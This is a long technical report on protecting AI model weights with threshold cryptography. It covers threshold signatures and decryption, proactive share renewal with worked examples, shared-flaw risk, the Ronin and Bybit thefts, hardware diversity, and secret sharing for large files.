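Bacho, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptively Secure Partially Non-Interactive Threshold Schnorr Signatures in the AGM*, designed ms-FROST and proved it secure in the algebraic group model. They also showed that an important class of proofs requires that model. Baecker, Gerhart and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Adaptive FROST with Identifiable Aborts from AOMDL*, added a way to identify the module responsible when signing fails. The FaFROST team argued to NIST that without this feature, a single misbehaving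 signer could stall the system indefinitely. *Adaptively-Secure Three Round Threshold Schnorr from DL* (2026) presents a three-round scheme that needs only the assumption behind ordinary Schnorr signatures. The previous scheme that needed only this assumption took five rounds.

*Glacius*, by Bacho, Das and colleagues, instead redesigns threshold Schnorr to rely on the DDH assumption. Crites points out that schemes of this type avoid the impossibility results because several private shares correspond to each public key, but they usually need extra proofs to identify a corrupt module. Das and colleagues' decryption scheme includes such proofs, which account for much of its added running time.

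### What carries over to decryption

Das and colleagues adapted the trick of adding shares of zero from a BLS signature scheme that Das and Ren had published in 2024. The obstacles found for signatures carry over less well to decryption. Standard threshold ElGamal has the same kind of public key shares as FROST, but the attack that Crites and Stewart describe ends in a forged Schnorr signature, and decryption doesn't involve one. A fast solution to their search problem would therefore threaten FROST but would not show how to read an encrypted data key.

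The halfway limit is irrelevant here because it comes from rewinding, which the decryption proof of Das and colleagues doesn't use. The competition over rounds is also irrelevant, since a module can answer a decryption request with a single message.

Decryption is also more vulnerable than signing because an adaptive attacker has longer to choose modules. Retiring a signing key makes its shares useless to an attacker, but someone who has already copied the encrypted weights and data key can take the last module he needs years later, as long as the old shares still exist.

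### What NIST asks designers to prove

In NIST's January 2026 call for threshold schemes, Brandão and Peralta require a proof of security against active corruption, in which the attacker controls the modules he takes and can make them break the protocol's rules. This proof may assume a static attacker. For adaptive corruption, designers must "technically argue" that critical properties survive, and key secrecy always counts as critical. Brandão and Peralta strongly prefer a proof here too, but do not require one because of the technical difficulties in the field. The adaptive requirement is mainly meant to exclude protocols that have a good static proof but would leak the key to an adaptive attacker, as in the example of the announced group.

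The required strength of about 128 bits may also refer to the static case. A team with a 50-of-100 scheme could meet that requirement while using the guessing argument to prove only 32 bits of security against an adaptive attacker. Brandão and Peralta encourage teams to state which parameters would give 128 bits in the adaptive case, and those parameters would be useful to a buyer comparing large schemes.

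The call set 19 October 2026 as the date for complete submissions but allowed for changes. NIST later said it would confirm the deadlines only after the last preview talks, which ended on 13 October. Its submissions page lists 60 preview write-ups and no complete packages, so there are no full specifications or security analyses to compare yet.

Forty of the 60 entries include signatures, and only seven are in the categories for public-key encryption, which cover threshold decryption of a data key. Several of those seven, such as Amber and Adamas, use lattices. FROST and FaFROST are on the list, but the decryption schemes by Shoup and by Das and colleagues do not appear by name.

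NIST also requires designers to discuss how their schemes could recover from a mobile attacker. In both games in this section, the attacker can corrupt at most t − 1 modules over the whole life of the key, but an intruder with enough years may corrupt more.

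## Does renewing the shares stop an attacker who takes modules one at a time?

Without renewal, an attacker who can break into only one module a year will hold three shares of a 3-of-5 scheme after three years, which is enough to reconstruct the secret. If the shares are renewed, he must break into three modules between one renewal and the next, because shares from different periods do not combine.

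An attacker who takes modules one at a time is a mobile adversary, an idea that comes from computer viruses. *How To Withstand Mobile Virus Attacks* (Ostrovsky and Yung, 1991) describes an attacker who can completely control any machines he chooses in each round, up to a fixed fraction of the network. When he leaves a machine, it restarts with clean software from read-only memory. The paper shows that if the fraction is small enough, the network can keep a secret even if he controls every machine at some point.

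Herzberg, Jarecki and colleagues, in *Proactive Secret Sharing* (1995), gave a more practical method for protecting secrets that an owner cannot easily change, such as a master key or Coca-Cola's formula. If a secret must last five years and the modules renew their shares weekly, the attacker has one week, instead of five years, to collect enough shares.

### Adding a sharing of zero

In the earlier 3-of-5 example, the secret is 11 and the five shares lie on the curve 11 + 3x + 5x², modulo 17. The modules renew them like this:

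1. Each module picks a random polynomial of the form ax + bx², which is zero at x = 0.
2. It sends every other module the value of that polynomial at the recipient's number, in encrypted form.
3. Each module adds the values it received, and its own, to its share.
4. It erases the old share and everything else it used in the calculation.

If the five polynomials add up to 2x + x², the shares change as follows:

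| Module | Old share | Share of zero | New share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 2 | 3 | 8 | 11 |
| 3 | 14 | 15 | 12 |
| 4 | 1 | 7 | 8 |
| 5 | 15 | 1 | 16 |

The new shares lie on 11 + 5x + 6x², which still gives the secret, 11, at x = 0. A thief who took modules 1 and 2 before the renewal and module 3 afterwards would calculate 3·2 − 3·3 + 12 = 9 instead of 11. No other calculation would help him, because for each of the 17 possible secrets, one old curve fits his two old shares and 17 new curves fit his new one, so he has no reason to prefer any candidate.

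A corrupt module could destroy the secret by using a polynomial that isn't zero at x = 0. If its constant term were 1, the secret would become 12. Herzberg and colleagues prevent this with Feldman's check. Each module publishes g raised to each of its coefficients except the constant term, so its values pass the check only if that term is zero. If module 2 complains that module 4 sent it a bad value, module 4 must reveal what it encrypted. The others can then see which of the two is cheating.

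The modules also need a way to restore a lost share. If the owner wipes module 4 after the renewal, the other modules can't send it their shares, because any three would reveal the secret. Each first adds to its share the value of a random polynomial that is zero at x = 4, such as (x − 4)(x + 1). Modules 1, 2 and 3 then send 16, 5 and 8. The curve through those values gives module 4's correct share, 8, at x = 4, but at x = 0 it gives 7 instead of the secret.

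### Three years with and without renewal

Suppose an attacker has a 1% chance of breaking into any given module each month, and each break-in is independent of the others. After three years without renewal, he has a 30% chance of having taken any given module and a 17% chance of having taken at least three of the five. If the owner renews the shares and restores every module each month, the attacker needs to take three modules in the same month. His chance of doing so is about 1 in 100,000 in any one month and 0.035% over the three years.

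| Shares renewed and modules restored | Chance of theft over three years |
|---|---|
| Never | 17% |
| Every year | 3.6% |
| Every month | 0.035% |
| Every week | 0.002% |

If the time between renewals is already short, halving it makes three break-ins within one interval about one-eighth as likely. There are then twice as many intervals, so the total risk falls to about a quarter. This assumes that break-ins happen at random times. An attacker who prepares three break-ins and carries them out on the same night gets the secret even if the modules renew their shares every week.

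The table also leaves out the time that renewal takes. A module holds both its old and new shares during renewal, so Herzberg and colleagues count a module corrupted during that time as corrupt in both the period before and the period after.

### Erasing, expelling and staying online

Renewal fails if the modules keep their old shares. Suppose the attacker takes module 1 in January, module 2 in May and module 3 in September. If modules 2 and 3 still have their January shares, he ends up with three January shares, enough to recover the secret. The three-year risk is then 17% again, however often the modules renew their shares.

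Ostrovsky and Yung recognised in 1991 that protection was impossible without erasure. Cojocaru, Kiayias and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Secret Sharing without Erasures*, removed the need for erasure by using quantum computation. The parties would communicate over ordinary channels but need quantum computers and a very strong form of encryption. Today's HSMs still need erasure.

The owner must also expel the attacker, because an intruder who remains inside a module sees that module's new share at every renewal. If the modules renew monthly but the owner expels intruders only once a year, the risk is 3.6%, the same as with yearly renewal. If the owner never expels them, the risk is 17%.

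Herzberg and colleagues assume that once someone detects an intruder, rebooting the module removes him. Their protocol can expose a module that sends bad values or has a damaged share, but it can't detect an intruder who copies the share and otherwise follows the protocol. An owner could avoid relying on detection by wiping and restoring modules on a schedule. If the intruder had altered the hardware, rebooting would not be enough and the owner would have to replace the module.

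A restored module also needs new communication keys. Otherwise, an attacker who had copied the old ones could read the values sent to it during renewal and use them to update the share he stole. In the protocol of Herzberg and colleagues, each module announces a new public key and signs the announcement with its old private key. An attacker who has that private key can announce a key of his own in the module's name. Two valid announcements from one module prove that someone has compromised it, and the owner must then reboot it. Ostrovsky and Yung add that the module needs fresh randomness, since an attacker who could predict its random numbers would know its next polynomial.

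Finally, enough honest modules must be online together. Herzberg and colleagues require an honest majority in every period, along with synchronised clocks and a channel that reaches every module. This is awkward for a retired model, whose owner might prefer to keep the modules switched off in separate vaults, because every renewal would bring them back onto a network.

Cryptocurrency owners have the same problem with devices they keep offline. *Refresh When You Wake Up* (Kondi, Magri and colleagues, 2019) describes a method for 2-of-n signature schemes in which any two devices renew the shares and the rest catch up later. It added 14% and 24% to the computation in two existing schemes. Larger thresholds are harder because the honest devices must agree on when to erase their old shares. If some erased them while others rejected the new ones, the owner could be left with too few matching shares.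 In slides for a later version, *Proactive Threshold Wallets With Offline Devices*, Kondi and colleagues report that such agreement is impossible in general if most of the devices taking part may be corrupt.

A threshold product might not include renewal. According to the forum post *Security of threshold schemes in the Threshold Call*, schemes submitted to NIST's call need not include any way to restore a corrupted module.

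### Replacing the modules

An owner will eventually want to replace the modules themselves. The old modules can transfer the secret to new ones without reassembling it. Each old module splits its own share with a fresh polynomial and sends one piece to each new module. Each new module then combines the pieces it receives, using the old modules' Lagrange weights, to get a share of the original secret.

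The new group can have a different size and threshold. *CHURP* (Maram, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) includes an efficient way to change the threshold, so an owner could move from 3-of-5 to 6-of-10 and keep the same wrapping key. However, any three of the old shares would still recover that key, so the higher threshold protects it only if the old shares are erased.

In these handovers, everyone may know which modules belong to the new group. That is dangerous if the group is a small committee chosen from a large population, because a mobile attacker who can corrupt a fixed fraction of the population could corrupt the entire committee. Benhamouda, Gentry and colleagues, in *Can a Public Blockchain Keep a Secret?* (2020), keep the members secret until they have finished their work:

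1. A lottery privately tells some participants that they are nominators. The winners can later prove that they won.
2. Each nominator secretly picks a member of the next committee and creates a new key pair for that person. It publishes the public key, along with the private key encrypted so that only the nominee can read it. The encryption also hides who the nominee is.
3. The current committee splits its shares and encrypts the pieces with the new public keys, without knowing who will receive them.
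4. Each current member erases its secrets before publishing its encrypted pieces.

When a participant publishes, it reveals that it was on the committee, but by then it holds nothing an attacker could steal. Any use of the secret also reveals who holds it, so the committee must pass the secret to a new committee after every use.

The method works only if the attacker controls less than about 29% of the population. If he controls a fraction f, about a fraction f of the nominators are corrupt and can choose corrupt members. Honest nominators choose at random, so about a fraction f of their choices are corrupt too. The corrupt fraction of the committee is therefore about f + f(1 − f), which reaches one half when f is 1 − √0.5, or about 29.3%.

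Even below that limit, the committee must be large enough to make an unlucky selection extremely unlikely. Benhamouda and colleagues calculated these sizes for a failure probability of at most 2^(−128) for secrecy and the same for availability:

| Corrupt fraction of the population | Expected committee size | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 889 | 425 |
| 10% | 1,556 | 788 |
| 15% | 3,068 | 1,590 |
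| 20% | 7,759 | 4,028 |
| 25% | 38,557 | 19,727 |

The sizes don't depend on the population, which suits a blockchain with millions of participants. A company guarding one model has no such population and would need decoys, as with SafetyPin. The company could more easily give shares to all its modules and renew the shares often.

### What newer designs have added

*Pivot* (2026), a design for servers that jointly compute a secret function, still uses the basic method of renewing shares, which is to add polynomials that are zero at x = 0. So does *FIPS 204-Compatible Threshold ML-DSA via Shamir Nonce DKG* (2026), a scheme for quantum-resistant signatures. Much of the recent progress has been in making renewal work on unreliable networks and with larger groups.

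In a synchronised protocol, an attacker who delays messages can make an honest module seem to have failed. Zhou, Schneider and Van Renesse showed in *APSS* (2005) how to renew shares without assuming that messages arrive on time. Protocols that don't rely on timely delivery usually tolerate fewer corrupt modules. The protocol in *Practical Asynchronous Distributed Key Reconfiguration and Its Applications* (Feng, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tolerates fewer than a third. Under that limit, five modules tolerate one corruption instead of two, and 101 tolerate 33 instead of 50.

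Feng and colleagues also address adaptive attackers. An earlier design saved work by publicly choosing a subcommittee of about 400 members to create the new key, but an attacker who saw the choice could corrupt most of them. In their newer design, every member contributes before a random draw selects about 30 contributions, only one of which has to be honest. In a test with 256 servers around the world, the design created a new shared key in about a minute, compared with 104 seconds for the best earlier method. An extension of the design hands over an existing secret instead of creating a new key.

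Other designs are faster. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimistic Asynchronous Dynamic-committee Proactive Secret Sharing*, measured handovers of 1.9 to 8 seconds for committees of 4 to 64 members. This gives an attacker little time to compromise a module while it holds both its old and new shares.

Two teams also avoided the mathematics that quantum computers threaten by using hash functions and symmetric encryption. *GoSSamer* (Xing, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports transferring 1,994 keys a second between committees of ten, compared with 85 for an earlier system. *Computationally and Communication Efficient Batched Asynchronous DPSS from Lightweight Cryptography* (Bandarupalli, Ji and colleagues, 2025) reports moving 100,000 secrets between committees of 112 in under a minute. A developer with one wrapping key doesn't need that capacity, but the results suggest that computing time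 is no longer a good reason to renew the shares rarely. The tests ran on ordinary servers, so they don't show how fast HSMs would be.

### What renewal cannot undo

Renewal protects the wrapping key while it remains split among the modules. Like SafetyPin's puncturing, it can't take back a data key that the modules have already released to a server.

Replacing the wrapping key doesn't help if a data key has leaked. Amazon Web Services (AWS) warns in *Rotate Amazon KMS keys* that rotation "will not mitigate the effect of a compromised data key". Rotation creates new key material for future encryption but leaves existing data keys, and the data they encrypt, unchanged. By default, AWS keeps the old key material so that customers can still decrypt old files. A thief who had copied an encrypted data key could therefore decrypt it later if he gained access to the old wrapping key.

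A developer could go further by encrypting the data key with a new wrapping key and destroying every share of the old one. Each measure protects against a different theft:

| Measure | What it makes useless to a thief | What he can still use |
|---|---|---|
| Renewing the shares | Fewer than t shares from an earlier period | A data key he already has |
| Replacing the wrapping key and destroying the old one | An encrypted data key he copied but hasn't opened, if he has fewer than t old shares | A data key he already has |
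| Re-encrypting the weights with a new data key | The old data key, if he hasn't copied the old encrypted weights | The old data key, if he has copied them |

Suppose a thief copies the encrypted weights in March but has no key. In April the developer renews the shares, replaces the wrapping key, re-encrypts the weights and deletes every copy of the old data key it knows about. In September the thief finds a forgotten memory dump from a server that loaded the model in February. The dump contains the old data key, so he can decrypt the weights he copied in March.

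## What if one flaw opens every module?

The theft figures so far, including those for renewal, assume that modules fail independently. Five modules of the same model, with the same firmware and administrators, don't fit that assumption, because a thief who finds a flaw in one has probably found it in all five.

Reliability engineers call this a common-cause failure. The simplest model of it adds one number to the binomial calculation. Let c be the chance that a single flaw or event opens every module, and let B be the binomial chance of losing t modules to separate break-ins. Then

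P = c + (1 − c) · B

The table keeps the earlier 5% risk per module and sets c at 1%.

| Scheme | No shared risk | 1% shared risk |
|---|---|---|
| One module | 5% | 5.95% |
| 3-of-5 | 0.12% | 1.11% |
| 6-of-10 | 0.0003% | 1.00% |
| 12-of-20 | 0.000000002% | 1.00% |

When break-ins were independent, going from 3-of-5 to 6-of-10 made theft about 420 times less likely. If a shared flaw is possible, the same change cuts the risk of theft by only a tenth, and adding more modules cannot bring it below 1%. Keeping the 3-of-5 scheme and halving the chance of a shared flaw would reduce the risk of theft to 0.62%.

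The 1%, like the 5%, is an illustration, but a far smaller figure would still matter. In a 3-of-5 scheme, the shared risk equals the risk from separate break-ins when c is about 1 in 860. In a 6-of-10 scheme, the two are equal when c is about 1 in 360,000, and it is hard to see how anyone could show that a vendor's firmware is that reliable.

Renewing the shares doesn't lower c, because a thief who opens all five modules on one night gets five shares from the same period. Hiding the cluster, as SafetyPin does, doesn't lower it either. If every device in a fleet of 3,100 has the same exploitable flaw, the attacker doesn't need to know which 40 hold a given user's shares.

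### Chips, firmware and the code around them

Exploiting a shared hardware flaw doesn't always require physical tampering. Mavroudis and colleagues cite a study in which Bernstein and others found faulty random number generators in certified smart cards. The faults let them factor 184 RSA public keys belonging to Taiwanese citizens without opening a card.

If all five modules had the same bad random number generator during distributed key generation, an attacker might predict all five random numbers and add them up to get the private key without stealing a share. One module with a good generator would be enough to keep the sum unpredictable.

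Mavroudis and colleagues treat honest mistakes and deliberate backdoors alike because either can expose the key. They report that factory tests catch common defects but often miss subtle ones, and that designers of malicious circuits have repeatedly evaded new detection methods.

A flaw can also sit in the software around a sound module. NCC Group (2024), a security consultancy, audited a system in which WhatsApp uses HSMs to protect its users' contact lists, and reported 13 findings. One was that the encryption of HSM sessions might reuse a nonce, a number that must never be used twice with the same key. An attacker could have exploited this to obtain contact information, and any additional HSMs would have had the same fault. WhatsApp addressed the findings before it released the system, which suggests that an outside audit is one practical way to reduce c.

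SGX, Intel's method of isolating code inside an ordinary processor, has a poorer security record than separate devices, according to Valsorda's *PINs for Cryptography with Hardware Secure Elements*. Signal's first key-recovery system relied on SGX alone.

### Nine keys and one employee

In March 2022, thieves took 173,600 ether and 25.5 million USDC, a digital currency pegged to the dollar, from Ronin, a blockchain built for the game Axie Infinity. Nine computers called validators approved Ronin's transactions, and a withdrawal needed signatures from five of them. Each validator had its own key rather than a share of one key, but an attacker still needed five of the nine.

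Ronin's own account, *Back to Building*, traces the theft to targeted phishing of one employee at Sky Mavis, the game's developer. The attacker then got into the company's systems and its four validators. The fifth validator belonged to a separate organisation, the Axie DAO. In November 2021, during a rush of users, the DAO had allowed Sky Mavis to sign transactions on its behalf. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody revoked the permission, and the attacker used it three months later.

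If each of nine validators had an independent 5% risk of being compromised, an attacker would get five of them about once in 30,000 attempts. In practice, the attacker only had to break into one company. Anyone judging a custody scheme should therefore count the people and organisations who can reach t shares, including through old permissions, as well as the modules.

Sky Mavis noticed the theft six days later, when a user could not withdraw his money. Ronin's *Community Alert* (2022) identifies the small number of validators as the root cause. More validators would have helped only if Sky Mavis had not controlled them too. After the theft, the company raised the threshold from five to eight, which would have stopped this attack because the thief had only five keys. However, the higher threshold reduces availability. Sky Mavis had originally chosen five because some validators kept falling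 behind the rest of the network, and under an eight-of-nine rule, two such validators are enough to block withdrawals.

### One screen for every approver

In February 2025, attackers stole about $1.5 billion from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange, without needing to steal any signing keys. Bybit kept the money in a cold wallet, one whose keys stay offline, and several employees had to approve each transfer through a web interface from another company, Safe{Wallet}.

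According to the Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist*, the attackers tricked a Safe{Wallet} developer, took over his workstation and stole temporary credentials for his employer's cloud account. The credentials let the attackers bypass multi-factor authentication, and they worked during the developer's normal hours to avoid notice. They then altered the wallet's interface, which, according to NCC Group's *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*, behaved normally except when Bybit was about to make a transfer. The interface showed Bybit's employees a routine internal payment, but the request they approved gave the attackers control of the wallet.

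The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine* (2025) reports the interim findings of Bybit's investigators, who traced the attack to Safe{Wallet}'s systems and found no break-in at Bybit. All the approvers would have seen the same false page even if there had been six of them instead of three.

A threshold scheme for weights has the same weakness if every approver relies on one screen. Honest modules could then act on genuine approvals of a false request. Valsorda notes that some security devices have their own display, so the user can check a request without trusting the computer. Bybit's signers had a hardware device, but *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft*, in Communications of the ACM, reports that they approved the transaction without verifying its full details on the device. For a data key, the device would have to show which server was requesting the key and for which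 model, in a form that approvers would actually read.

### The same mathematics in every module

The extreme case is a weakness in the cryptography itself. An attacker who could solve the discrete logarithm problem could compute a threshold ElGamal private key from the public key without corrupting any module, and a 51-of-101 scheme would take no longer to break than a 3-of-5. Renewing the shares wouldn't help, because it leaves the public key unchanged. The attacker could also decrypt an encrypted data key copied years earlier.

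In a joint statement of 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI disclosed that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in "some of the cryptography that protects the internet" while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The companies reported them to the US government and say they are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which rest on different mathematics. Both companies now plan to move their own systems to those standards by the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now, and to finish critical systems earlier.

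The statement doesn't name an algorithm or say how much computing an attack would take, whether anyone has broken a full-size key, or whether the two companies found the same weakness. The companies are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

The recommended remedy is post-quantum cryptography, so the weaknesses are presumably in the older public-key methods it replaces, which include elliptic-curve ElGamal. This is only an inference, and The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) points out that the statement leaves open whether elliptic curves are affected. It also compares two government notices of 2 December. In one, three federal bodies found no immediate and widespread threat. In the other, the National Security Agency alone called the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems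 protecting sensitive information".

Owners of model weights have more reason to worry than the general public, because a thief can store the encrypted files until an attack becomes practical.

Moving to newer mathematics carries its own risk. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had helped its researchers significantly weaken HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. NIST was evaluating HAWK at the time, and no production system was affected. The model finished the research in about 60 hours, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES*. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, explains that the attack runs in a few hours against a weaker version of HAWK. Anyone with the code can therefore check whether it recovers keys, but outsiders cannot check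 the December findings this way.

If AI systems can search firmware for flaws as quickly, c will rise for every owner whose modules run that firmware, at least until the vendor issues a patch. The companies say one reason for their testing is that finding a weakness early gives defenders time to fix it.

One precaution is to combine two kinds of encryption so that an attacker has to break both. Connell and colleagues describe a channel between the servers of SVR3, Signal's newer recovery system, that adds post-quantum protection to conventional encryption. Protecting a wrapping key in the same way would require a threshold version of a post-quantum method, and work on that is still at an early stage.

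Shamir's sharing by itself would survive any such discovery, because its secrecy doesn't depend on a hard problem. Modules that only store shares of a data key have no public key to attack. They would have to send their shares to the server, over a channel that itself needs encryption, and the server would rebuild the data key. The server also ends up with the data key under threshold decryption, so for a single model the owner gives up less than it might seem by storing shares instead.

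### Buying from different makers

The usual defense against shared hardware flaws is to use modules with different designs, so that one flaw should not open them all. How much this helps depends on how the owner divides the modules among vendors. Suppose each vendor independently has a 1% chance of a flaw that opens all of its modules, and each module otherwise has the usual 5% risk.

| Scheme | Modules from each vendor | Chance of theft |
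|---|---|---|
| 3-of-5 | 5 | 1.11% |
| 3-of-5 | 3 and 2 | 1.25% |
| 3-of-5 | 2, 2 and 1 | 0.44% |
| 3-of-5 | 1 from each of five | 0.19% |
| 6-of-10 | 10 | 1.00% |
| 6-of-10 | 2 from each of five | 0.006% |

Splitting five modules between two vendors is less secure than buying them all from one. A flaw at the vendor with three modules still exposes the secret, and a flaw at the other now gives a thief two of the three shares needed. Using several vendors helps only when none of them supplies t modules. With five vendors, adding modules improves security again, and going from 3-of-5 to 6-of-10 makes theft about 30 times less likely.

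Myst, the smart-card prototype described earlier, takes diversity further by requiring a response from all three makers in a group. The key is safe if one of the three chips is honest. Mavroudis and colleagues calculate the chance that a group of k chips is secure as

1 − (chance that one chip is bad)^k

If each maker's chip has a 5% chance of being bad, all three chips in a group would be bad in one of 8,000 cases. Even then, the key stays safe as long as the attackers don't cooperate. For example, if three rival governments had each sabotaged one maker, each would hold a single share that is useless on its own.

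The design is fast enough for nearly any use. A decryption takes 119 milliseconds, and the full board can perform 315 a second. Signing is slower, at 77 a second, and generating a key takes about 0.3 seconds longer with three chips than with one. A developer that unlocks a model twice a year would need only one group.

The formula assumes independence between makers rather than between chips. If there were also a 0.1% chance of a flaw common to all three makers, the total risk would rise from about 0.01% to 0.11%. Mavroudis and colleagues acknowledge two possible sources of a common flaw. All the chips run the same program with the same cryptographic parameters, and an error in either would void the guarantee. Also, if different factories build a chip from one company's design, the scheme protects only against sabotage in the factories.

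Signal's SVR3 uses different operators as well as different hardware. It runs in trusted execution environments (TEEs), also called enclaves, which are processor features that isolate running code and data from the machine's owner. One part runs on Intel's SGX in Microsoft's cloud, another on AMD's SEV-SNP in Google's, and the third on Nitro in Amazon's. An attacker must compromise all three. Connell and colleagues reason that because vendors patch many flaws quickly, the attacker would have to find and exploit a flaw in each type of enclave before Signal could replace the first one compromised.

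In tests, a recovery took 365 milliseconds on average. The test system cost $2,110 a month and could serve ten million users, or $0.0025 per user per year. A developer with a single key would pay the full amount, about $25,000 a year, which is negligible next to the cost of training a frontier model. By the time of the 2024 paper, Signal had released part of SVR3 to millions of users and was still deploying the rest.

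### What mixing costs

Myst and SVR3 both need every member of a group to respond, so one failure can lock the owner out. Myst's groups all contain the same three makes of chip, so a maker that had shipped malicious chips could disable all 40 groups. Mavroudis and colleagues accepted this because a chip that stops responding is easier to notice and replace than one that covertly leaks data. Ordinary wear is less of a problem because it disables one group at a time.

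SVR3 copies data across servers within each cloud so that it can survive crashes. The production system has seven servers in each cloud, and a cloud keeps working after any two crash. Copying a secret normally makes it less secure, as in the 1-of-5 scheme, but here it adds little risk because the seven servers run the same code on the same type of hardware, so a flaw in one is likely to be in all of them.

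A weak module cannot reduce secrecy below what the others provide if every module must respond, but if any three of five are enough, a thief can concentrate on the weak ones. Suppose an owner has two modules with a 5% risk each and, for variety, buys three from less careful makers with a 20% risk each. The chance of theft is then 1.8%, even if no vendor has a shared flaw. Five of the better modules from one vendor would have been safer, at 1.11%, even with the 1% risk of a shared flaw.

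Different products also need different code. The standard programming interface for Myst's smart cards lacked some operations the protocol needed. The makers' own interfaces often had them and usually protected better against attacks that measure a chip from outside, but code written for one maker's interface would not run on another's chips. The researchers therefore wrote a common library to use where nothing better was available. Such a library makes a mixed system easier to build, but any mistake in it is present on every chip that uses it.

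SVR3 has similar complications. Its servers keep users' data only in memory, so Signal cannot restart a machine to install a processor update without losing the data on it, and has to replace the machines one by one. A change to the server code takes longer. Servers running different versions are not allowed to exchange data, so each user's app has to move that user's secret to the new servers. A new version of the app takes about 90 days to reach everyone, and Signal must run the old and new servers side by side until then.

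Signal also writes the server code for all three clouds and the app that every user runs. To limit what a malicious employee could do, Signal publishes the code, and the app connects only to servers whose hardware attests that they are running an approved version. The list of approved versions is in the app, so users still have to trust it. Connell and colleagues considered dividing the system among separate organisations instead, but concluded that reliable ones are difficult and expensive to find.

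## Do the guarantees hold when the secret is terabytes long?

The guarantees so far protect a short key. Whether they extend to the 2 TB of weights encrypted under that key depends on how a proof defines security. Under the kind of definition used for SafetyPin, weights get the same protection as a phone backup, provided the owner stays within the cipher's limits. A stronger kind of definition cannot be met for any long file encrypted under a short key, including a phone backup. Weights and backups differ more in how people use them and in what a thief can do with part of a copy.

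### Sharing the weights themselves

An owner could skip the data key and split the weights directly with Shamir's scheme. Each share would be as long as the weights, so a 3-of-5 scheme would take up 10 TB.

In any scheme with perfect secrecy, each share must be at least as long as the file. A thief with two shares cannot rule out any possible file, but a third share determines which one is correct. The third share therefore needs at least as many possible values as there are possible files. Aureliano, Cohen and D'Oliveira (2025), in *Optimal Computational Secret Sharing*, credit this bound to Karnin and colleagues and add that if the secret is compressible, the bound applies to its compressed size.

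HSMs cannot hold shares that are terabytes long. The largest HSM in the comparison by Dauterman and colleagues stores about 2 megabytes, so one share would fill roughly 950,000 of them, costing about $18 billion. Ordinary disks could hold the shares, but they don't authenticate requests to read them.

Renewing the shares would also be slow, because each of the five holders would have to send 2 TB to each of the other four, or 40 TB in total. With a 32-byte key, the same exchange takes 640 bytes, not counting the checks.

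In return, secrecy would no longer depend on a cipher, but this is hard to achieve in practice, according to *Secret Sharing Made Short* (Krawczyk, 1993). Most real systems encrypt the shares in transit or generate the random coefficients with a pseudorandom generator, and either step makes secrecy depend on a computational assumption again. To avoid both, the owner of 2 TB of weights would need 4 TB of truly random numbers and a courier to deliver each disk.

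### Encrypting first and sharing only the key

Krawczyk's own method gives up perfect secrecy and makes the shares much shorter. For a 3-of-5 scheme, it works like this:

1. The owner encrypts the weights with a random data key.
2. The owner turns the encrypted file into five fragments, any three of which are enough to rebuild it. Each fragment is a third as long as the file.
3. The owner splits the data key into five Shamir shares.
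4. Each holder receives one fragment and one share of the key.

Each holder stores about 0.67 TB, and the five together store 3.33 TB. Three full copies of the encrypted file would also survive the loss of any two, but they would take up 6 TB.

Step 2 uses information dispersal, which Rabin invented. Dispersal can use the same polynomials as Shamir's scheme, but every coefficient carries data. In the earlier polynomial, 11 + 3x + 5x², 11 was the secret and 3 and 5 were random. In a dispersal scheme, 11, 3 and 5 would be three consecutive numbers from the file. The five fragments would be the same as the earlier shares (2, 3, 14, 1 and 15), and any three of them would give back all three numbers.

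Dispersal alone does not keep the file secret. The first fragment, 2, is the sum of the three numbers modulo 17, so a thief who had that fragment and knew two of the numbers could calculate the third. The owner therefore has to encrypt the file before dispersing it.

Krawczyk's proof shows that secrecy now depends only on the cipher. Anyone with an attack that learns about the weights from two holders' shares could use it to break the cipher itself. Given an encrypted file, the attacker would make the fragments, generate two random numbers as key shares, and run the attack on them. The attack would work as well as it does on real shares, because two real key shares are also just random numbers. The security loss in the proof does not grow with the number of holders.

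Krawczyk says that the method also withstands an attacker who chooses each holder after seeing the previous one's share. This is probably because the invented key shares in the argument above can be handed over in any order. The simulator for threshold ElGamal failed because it had to match each module's public verification key, but Shamir's shares have no such keys.

Aureliano and colleagues shortened the shares further by using pieces of the encrypted file as the random coefficients when splitting the key. For a 1,024-bit secret and a 256-bit key in a 2-of-3 scheme, each share is 640 bits, compared with 768 in Krawczyk's method and 1,024 in Shamir's. They prove that no scheme can produce shorter shares, under reasonable assumptions about the cipher. For 2 TB of weights in a 3-of-5 scheme, each share is only 21 bytes shorter than in Krawczyk's method, so Krawczyk's method is close enough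 to the limit.

### Checking the fragments

A corrupt holder could spoil the rebuilt file by returning an altered fragment. To guard against this, Krawczyk's paper includes a version in which the holders also keep hashes of one another's fragments and key shares. The hashes are encoded so that the owner can recover them even if a few holders return false copies, and can then discard any piece that doesn't match its hash.

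Bellare and Rogaway (2007), in *Robust Computational Secret Sharing and a Unified Account of Classical Secret-Sharing Goals*, found a gap in this version. Their counterexample is a 2-of-3 scheme that encrypts the file with a one-time pad. A thief who corrupts one holder gets the ciphertext, one share of the key and a hash of the second holder's data. If he has narrowed the file down to two candidates, he can compute the key that would encrypt each candidate to that ciphertext, then use the key and his stolen share to compute the second holder's share. He hashes the result for each candidate and checks which one matches the hash he stole.

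This doesn't threaten weights encrypted with AES, because nobody knows how to work out an AES key from a file and its ciphertext. Bellare and Rogaway prove that the version with hashes is secure if the cipher has this property and the hash behaves like a random oracle. Their proof covers an attacker who corrupts holders one at a time, which they believe no earlier formal definition of secret sharing did. It limits his advantage to

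(cipher advantage) + 2qn · (chance of recovering the key) + (2q + n²)/2^h

where q is the number of hashes he computes, n is the number of holders and h is the length of a hash in bits.

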